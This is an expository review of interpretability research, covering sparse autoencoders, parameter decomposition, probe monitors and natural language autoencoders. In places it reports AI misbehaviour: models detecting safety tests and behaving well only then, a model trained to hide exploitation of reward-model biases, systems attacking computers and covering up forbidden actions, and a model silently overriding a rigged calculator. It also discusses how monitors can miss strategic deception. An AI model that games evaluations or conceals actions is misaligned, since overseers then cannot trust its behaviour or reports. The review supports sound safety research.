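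Nothing in this procedure gives a latent a name. Researchers have a language model describe it and then score the description, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2's neurons. (A good score is weak evidence by itself, since such scores fail to tell trained networks from random ones, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports.)

The reconstruction also leaves something out. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$ in the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. When they did this with a 16-million-latent SAE for one layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as if it had been trained with 10% of its compute. Late in training, even a large increase in compute improves predictions only slightly, so the loss was smaller than the 10% figure suggests. Still, the missing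 part clearly contained things that GPT-4 used.

### From latents to steps

A list of concepts doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. For that, researchers use transcoders. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder looks at what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each latent now represents a small step that adds a particular vector to the stream if the input contains a particular pattern. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which used cross-layer transcoders. Their latents read from the stream at one layer and can write to several later ones. Researchers can use them to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on a single prompt.

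To build the graph, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add correction terms for its errors, and hold the attention patterns fixed. Between nonlinear steps, the remaining computation is only multiplication and addition, so they can split a latent's input into contributions from earlier latents. Suppose a "Dallas" latent has a strength of 3, and its output direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the input weights of a "Texas" latent. Then "Dallas" contributes 1.5 to "Texas". The researchers discard small contributions and group latents with similar meanings.

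Anthropic's best-known graph traces the Dallas question that Arora and colleagues later studied with neurons. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the graph shows the same two steps, with "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin", rather than a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Many graphs are less clear. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. One problem is that the method holds attention fixed, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for adding that information to the graphs in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its series of interpretability papers.

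### The case for understanding everything

The 2025 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is probably the most ambitious statement of this view. He recalls that most neurons in language models were "an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. SAEs changed his mind about what was possible. In 2024 Anthropic extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of the time, and used an AI system to label them.

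One strength of the methods for separating concepts is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. A researcher using a probe would probably not have thought to look for "genres of music that express discontent", one of the features found. The features also affected behaviour. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The tools have helped in at least one realistic exercise, in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with help from interpretability.

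The bridge experiment is better evidence of what a direction can do than of what it normally does, because the researchers turned it up artificially. The exercise doesn't show how much the interpretability tools helped, because Amodei doesn't say that the teams needed them. His figures also suggest that the list of concepts is far from complete. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

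Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find deception, power-seeking and other faults in even very advanced models. He would "bet strongly" on achieving this within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer-term goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", which is about a year away as of December 2026. That goal requires less than full understanding, because a tool could detect most problems without listing most concepts. A tool could also list millions of concepts and still miss the ones behind a serious problem.

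### Units of the data or units of the model

A more basic worry is that SAEs may be finding the wrong features. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the activation values, from features of the model, which are the units its computations use. They argue that a method that studies each layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

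Their clearest example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose its later layers read colour and shape separately. The model's own units are then "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", and every object needs two of them. An SAE with four latents can represent each object with just one active latent, by learning "blue square", "red square" and so on, and it will learn these because its training rewards sparsity. These latents are easy to name and describe the activations perfectly, but they aren't the units the later layers use.

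An SAE can also describe structure that the model does not use. For example, a network's two inputs, $x$ and $y$, might always fall on a complicated curve in the data, even though the network treats them as unrelated. The activations are computed from the inputs, so the curve will show up in them, and an SAE may describe it faithfully. Real text has many regularities that a given model never learned to use.

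In a third example, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, the one that gives $x^2$, and the activations alone don't reveal which direction that is. If a layer runs thousands of such computations in overlapping groups of neurons, an SAE could return many directions that look related to the right subject but don't match the ones the next layer uses.

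How much this matters depends on what people want from the list. Someone who wants to know whether a model has detected a red square can use a "red square" latent, whatever units the model itself uses. Someone who wants to follow the computation will see separate connections from "red square" and "red circle" to a circuit that depends only on colour, and would see a hundred connections if there were a hundred shapes. One author accepted in the discussion of the post that this is "not a knockdown argument". The examples show how an SAE could go wrong, but don't establish how often this happens.

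Bushnaq and Chughtai say that a method needs information about how the model uses its activations. Transcoders have some of this information because they use both the input and the output of an MLP. But Bushnaq and Chughtai doubt that the standard versions handle every example. Another remedy is to study the weights, which contain all of the model's computations.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition does this, and the most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from Goodfire. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published it in May, half a year before their colleagues argued that neurons were readable after all. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

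$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta, \qquad Wx = \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c + \Delta x$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. If $v_c = (1, 0)$, $u_c = (0, 2)$ and the input is $(3, 5)$, the piece reads 3 and writes $(0, 6)$. The small remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. A neuron's output weights are one such piece, whose read direction picks out that neuron alone, but VPD can use other directions. It can also use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it handle superposition.

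There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a standard for a good split. VPD favors pieces that the model doesn't need most of the time. A second network takes the model's activations as input and estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training lowers these estimates but requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are weakened or removed.

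Under VPD's rule, the output has to stay the same when unimportant pieces are removed in any combination. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a looser test, even though removing either one alone would change the output. An even worse split could give every training example its own piece, which would reproduce the model's outputs but reveal nothing about how it works. That split fails under VPD's rule because the pieces for other examples interfere when they are switched back on. There are too many combinations to try, so training uses some chosen at random and some chosen by an adversary, an automatic search for the combinations that damage the output most.

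This answers much of the objection. If a later layer reads colour and shape separately, its weights contain a direction for colour and another for shape, whatever combinations appear in the data. But the weights aren't labelled. A commenter on Bushnaq and Chughtai's post pointed out that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it was safe, if they didn't know what A and B were. Goodfire's researchers label each piece by looking at the text on which it matters, much as others label latents.

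### What VPD found in a small model

Goodfire took apart a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces, and training used about 10,000. A typical token needed 205. When the team doubled or quadrupled the number of pieces available, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders given more latents split old concepts into narrower ones. VPD also worked on attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have worked less well. For example, it found a pair of pieces that spans several attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) and makes the model look back at recent tokens.

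One of their traces shows what the adversary adds. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Two main routes lead to this prediction. One carries the femaleness of "princess" forward through the attention in the last layer, and removing one piece of it changes the top prediction to "his". The other responds to "lost" and makes pronouns like "her" more likely.

Six pieces from these routes raise the probability of "her" to 0.895 when everything else is switched off. But when the adversary chose which of the supposedly irrelevant pieces to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. An account that held up much better needed 150 pieces, and the researchers didn't try to understand all of them. The neuron circuits of Arora and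 colleagues passed easier tests, in which all the other neurons stayed at their average values.

VPD doesn't fully meet its own standard either. With only the pieces marked as important, the small model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. An adversary with 20 steps to search for a damaging combination did moderate harm, and one with 320 steps ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring perfect robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine random noise in unused pieces into something harmful, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

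The researchers also edited by hand a part of the model that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output so that the model turned emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects, but a conventional method trained on 947 examples did better, and the researchers say they chose an easy case. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the eventual aim as understanding networks well enough to design them intentionally.

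### Whether it works on larger models

When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum, they wrote that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The early evidence from outside Goodfire is discouraging for VPD itself. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran VPD on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. A judge model saw four texts on which one piece was active and one text on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For VPD's pieces, the judge succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B.

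The alternative that Cao and colleagues propose scored between 57% and 68%. It learns weight pieces and activation features together, and switches each piece on only when its matching feature is active. It also learns from the output of the matrix itself, while VPD relies on the model's final output, many layers later. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, and someone who knew it better might get better results. But if their result holds up, activations are still needed to find good pieces in the weights. That would fit Bushnaq and Chughtai's suggestion to use weights "instead of or to supplement" activations.

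All of these methods look for parts that are rarely active, which raises a different doubt. A commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. For example, a model trained into a habit of deception might use the relevant circuit almost constantly. VPD can find pieces that are nearly always active, such as the pair that looks back at recent tokens. But according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, it would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all were active on every token.

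The other obstacle is compute, and one way to use less is to decompose only part of the model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the components that handle a chosen kind of input and leave everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7% of the compute that the full decomposition had taken. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with almost no effect on how the model handled other text.

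## The view that partial readings are enough

Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only part of a model to save compute, whereas supporters of the third view don't expect to need the rest. They start with a practical question, such as whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, and judge a method by whether it helps answer that question. They argue that people can make AI systems safer without a complete account of how those systems work, and that one probably won't arrive before very capable systems do. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had both put a lot of work into SAEs, have moved towards this view.

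### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and had cut back its research on SAEs, which had done poorly on several practical tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. It now considers this a tactical mistake. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what reducing the error without eliminating it would make possible.

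The team now works on what it calls proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for problems researchers expect to face with later ones. One example is finding a goal that somebody has hidden in a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. It designs new methods only if those fail. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five, in case artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives that soon.

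The main example for this view comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering direction for "this is a test" from the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones, and SAEs didn't beat it.

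The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, but they still repaired a test that had stopped working. It is less clear exactly what the 8% measures, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, and some of the misbehaviour could have come from the steering itself. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

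Anthropic announced its own change a year later. Its team had mainly worked towards "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic science on how models think and generalise, at several levels of description.

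DeepMind's team stresses its disappointment with the old programme, while Lindsey starts from the need for answers now. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also worries that the written reasoning of capable models will reveal less of that thinking. If anything, the new programme is closer than the old one to Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

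### Probes as monitors

The cheapest tool for such work is the probe. Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its model for help with making a weapon. It collects a few thousand requests and labels each one as about weapons or not. It then runs the model on all of them, saves the activation $h$ from one layer, and fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

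The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make $p$ high on the weapons requests and low on the others. The model itself doesn't change. If $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and a new request produces the activation $(1.5, 0.5)$, the sum is $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and the score is about 0.82. The company chooses a threshold, perhaps 0.9, above which a person or a slower system examines the request more closely.

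Running the probe takes almost no extra compute. The model has already computed $h$, so for Llama 3.1 8B the probe adds 4,096 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 8 billion. A company could run hundreds of probes on every conversation, for topics, languages, signs of deception or anything else it can find labelled examples of.

But a weapons probe won't detect fraud, because nobody trained it on fraud. It can also learn the wrong thing. If most of the weapons requests in the training set were long, the probe might partly detect length. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail on a model that deceived people strategically. Steering directions made from contrasting prompts have the same limitation, since somebody has to choose the contrast.

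One way to avoid choosing is to use the model's own vocabulary as the list of possible concepts. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes at a middle layer affect what the model computes later, averages these estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to translate an activation into tokens. An improved version from October 2026 works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. It is still one linear map per layer, so applying it takes little compute. But a list of tokens can't express much. It might include "Russian" without making clear whether the text is in Russian, about Russia, or by someone the model takes for a Russian speaker.

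### Models that answer questions about activations

Sentences can make such distinctions, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. One method, LatentQA, starts with conversations in which an instruction establishes some fact, such as a user telling an assistant to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics. Researchers take activations from that conversation, insert them into a second model's input in place of token embeddings, and train that model to answer questions such as how the assistant engages the user. Later researchers named these models activation oracles and found that they answer better if they are first trained to recover text from activations.

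People can ask an oracle questions that nobody has trained a probe for. But the oracle itself has to be trained on questions with known answers, and what it learns from these easy cases may not carry over to the ones people care about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained some oracles and found that a simple rewording of a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When the researchers asked one about a response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it described how to make brand names memorable.

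A question can suggest an answer. If someone asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question makes that seem plausible. These oracles were trained with a simple recipe on one narrow set of questions, so better ones may be possible.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main subject of the same paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is a method that needs neither questions nor labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, except that a short piece of text takes the place of the list of latents. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

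- The activation verbalizer receives one activation $h$ in place of a token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor receives only that description and tries to produce the original activation. It uses the model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, plus a final linear step.

Training tries to make the reconstruction accurate:

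$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)} \left[ \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over many activations and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1 first. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

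$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\, \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing $\bar{h}$ every time gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance from $\bar{h}$ is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, because gradients can't pass back through the discrete words it outputs. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

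The loss does not require the descriptions to be in readable English. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement stage, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

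The researchers checked the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions read like a report of somebody's thoughts partly because the first examples, used for the warm start, came from a model told to imagine thoughts, so their style is not evidence that the network thinks this way.

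NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. An NLA then generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so reading every token of a transcript is impractical if the transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens. A company could use a probe to watch all of its traffic and an NLA to study the few conversations that look worrying.

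### Rhymes, rewards and Russian

Some of what an NLA reports can be checked by experiment. Anthropic researchers had already found that an older Claude model chose its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

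$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Only about half the attempts worked, and some of the others produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, although an older, smaller model did.

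The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect behaviour. It's weaker evidence that the original description was right, because pushing the model towards "mouse" and away from "rabbit" might change the rhyme even if the model hadn't already chosen one.

A second experiment partly deals with this. Opus 4.6 normally gives an odd number when asked for one. When its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. The edit contained no answer for the model to repeat, so the direction must have affected something before the choice of number. But the model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile,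 and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The best evidence for NLAs comes from a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Someone reading only the transcript would probably have blamed the mention of vodka. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

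The researchers suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, which would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the data and found such pairs. Retraining without them would have been a stricter test of the cause, but the NLA had led to a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong. A probe would not have helped at the start, because nobody knew what to look for.

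### A hidden motive

The researchers also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had read documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the automatic graders used in training), such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. An AI agent then questioned the model and tried to work out why it behaved strangely. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

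Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

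That is a clear improvement on a hard task, though the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The grading may also have favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it, but the change helps tools that supply such evidence. The NLA helped agents that could search the data from every stage of the model's training, and these agents mostly looked in the later stages. It didn't help agents that could search only the documents from the first stage, because they often found the fictitious study almost at once.

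### False details and unspoken beliefs

The descriptions contained many false statements. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though nothing like it appeared in the text. Another, about a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that did not appear in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

A false detail can survive because it may help reconstruction. Suppose an activation is $(1, 0)$, where the first number stands for Korean royal history and the second for mention of a particular king. If the description is "a historical text", the reconstructor might produce $(0.5, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.25. If it is "a text about King Jungjong", the reconstructor might produce $(0.9, 0.3)$, with an error of 0.10. The second description scores better even though it is false. A true and equally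 specific description would score better still, but the verbalizer would have to generate it first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes. Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to judge whether an individual claim was true. The researchers found these patterns for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and don't know whether they hold for claims about a model's reasoning.

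This matters most for beliefs that a model doesn't express. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found similar signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a test. It also found them on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

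Nobody can check the NLA's readings directly against what a model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief. The readings moved in the expected direction. They were higher on tests than in ordinary use, rose when the researchers steered the model towards "this is a test", and fell when they steered it away. They fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test questions more realistic.

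These results rule out the possibility that the readings are just noise, but they don't fully rule out the possibility that the verbalizer adds the idea of a test itself. Because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude, it can recognize benchmark questions. It might take an activation that encodes "multiple-choice chemistry question" and infer that the question is a test. Making the question more realistic would then change the reading without giving any evidence about the model's belief. The steering experiment avoids this problem because the text of the question stays the same. But in that experiment the researchers added the concept of a test to the activations, so the result shows that the verbalizer can read the concept, not that the model had it without steering.

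Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains. They suspect that it does so less than a model answering a follow-up question would, because it receives only one activation and can't combine clues from the whole conversation. They also argue that a verbalizer might report honestly on a deceptive model, since its training rewards a full description. Both are reasonable guesses. They say the percentages are useful only for comparing conditions, and that nobody should take 20% to mean that the model believes 20% of the time that it is in a test.

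The method also misses things. In the blackmail test, the model wrote openly about being in a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, partly because the researchers read only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each long response. But the descriptions often didn't mention the suspicion even right beside the words where the model stated it. A lack of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

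### Why work on full understanding might continue

DeepMind's change of direction was controversial. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that the most important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that people who think such improvements can greatly reduce the risks from AI should usually prefer them.

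*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that researchers who judge their field by practical results will stop producing understanding. It argues that NLAs fail both as a source of understanding and in practice, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the thoughts the verbalizer reports can be fabricated. The first complaint is right, and the NLA researchers make it themselves. The Russian case is good evidence against the claim that NLAs fail in practice.

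Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and asks supporters of the approach to show results on tasks as well. Some of its pessimism may be out of date, because it listed superposition among the main obstacles before Goodfire's parameter decomposition and the neuron studies of 2026. Cammarata thinks researchers can now run experiments on a network's own neurons, with many AI agents working at once, without untangling the network first. If he is even partly right, reverse-engineering will take less time than DeepMind assumed.

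The practical methods also rely on the ambitious ones. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and the researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, the researchers chose to read a layer where earlier work with SAEs had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the biases but didn't connect them to reward models.

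## The view that capable networks stay opaque

Supporters of the fourth view think that the more a network can do, the more of its workings people will be unable to follow and check. They therefore doubt that leaving most of a network unexplained will be a choice, as it is for supporters of partial readings. They argue that a very large network may have no description that is both short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to rely on. They also argue that networks may succeed by using concepts that people don't have, and that researchers have explained only a tiny share of what a leading model computes. These arguments are separate, so answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

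### Opaque to whom

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if human experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. Early Opus 4.6's Russian replies raised both problems. The NLA's descriptions showed that the model was treating Russian as relevant before it answered, but researchers had to search the training data to find the source of the habit.

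To find the source of each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), adds one suspect property and asks whether the result is opaque. Nonlinear functions don't make it opaque, since if-then rules are already nonlinear. Hidden variables don't either. But a tree with a million nested rules is inference-opaque, even though each rule is easy to read. He concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity, and he has found no example of a small model that has it. Training-opacity comes from learning on batches of data whose order affects the result, so even a network with two parameters has it if nobody recorded the order.

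The three arguments are all about inference-opacity. Søgaard's definition assumes a human expert and asks for an explanation that holds in general, so a network that is opaque by that definition may not be opaque to another reader or for a narrower purpose. Søgaard also discusses a distinction by the philosopher Zerilli, who calls a system fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and intelligible if they can inspect it step by step. Søgaard is right to reject Zerilli's view that only linear systems are intelligible, but the distinction is still useful. A person could inspect the million-rule tree step by step without ever being able to take it in as a whole.

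### Short or accurate

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that explaining a leading model in terms a person can keep in mind would mean compressing it at least a billionfold. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar point about image recognition in 2018, saying that if there were simple rules for telling whether a picture contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

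A short explanation can still capture the main patterns, but it will leave out exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that models need much of their complexity for cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that dangerous failures often occur in these cases.

Søgaard compares the problem to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a shorter summary has to leave out more of the story. He writes the trade-off as a quantity to minimise. In slightly different notation, it is:

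$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(E(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(E)$$

$M$ is the model and $E$ is the explanation, treated as a simpler model that makes its own predictions. The function $\ell$ measures how much the two disagree on an input $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reader values brevity. Suppose a model decides whether to answer or refuse 1,000 requests. One rule predicts all but 40 of its decisions, 20 rules predict all but 10, and 500 rules predict every one. If each wrong prediction and each rule adds 1 to the total, the totals are 41, 30 and 500, so the 20 rules are best. For a reader who gives each rule five times as much weight, the totals are 45, 110 and 2,500, so the single rule is best.

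The sum counts every error equally, which is a problem for safety. The 10 decisions that the 20 rules miss could be the ones where the model helps somebody build a weapon, and the explanation would still be 99% accurate.

Hendrycks and Hiscott give one good example from a large model. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible, but these did less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was still incomplete.

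Still, a network's file size is a poor guide to its complexity. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and Søgaard cites methods that discard 95% of parameters with only a small drop in performance. What remains is still too much for a person to follow, since 5% of a million parameters is 50,000, but an explanation of a model with terabytes of weights doesn't have to be that large.

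A description can also be long but easy to understand, like a telephone directory, which has no short and accurate summary. Some of a language model's parameters must store facts of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the rest must contain regularities, because a model that handles inputs it has never seen must have found some structure in its training data, and structure makes compression possible. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

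How much the compression argument matters therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to correct one known fault needs an accurate description of only the relevant part, and the subject-verb circuit of about 200 neurons shows that such a part can be fairly small. Guaranteeing that a model will never do a certain thing is much harder, because the exception could be anywhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering rather than giving up on reading networks. This method finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, much as probes and steering do. In practice, their position is close to the view that partial readings are enough.

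### Concepts that people don't have

The compression argument would apply even if a network used only familiar concepts, but some of its concepts may also be unfamiliar. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) argues that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. For example, image models use certain texture patterns that predict the right label but that people don't use. Amodei mentions models that predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that biologists often can't understand, although he thinks interpretability has begun to help.

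Freiesleben defines a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. For example, nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. People might be able to learn a concept they lack today, so a network would stay opaque for good only if it used concepts that people could never learn.

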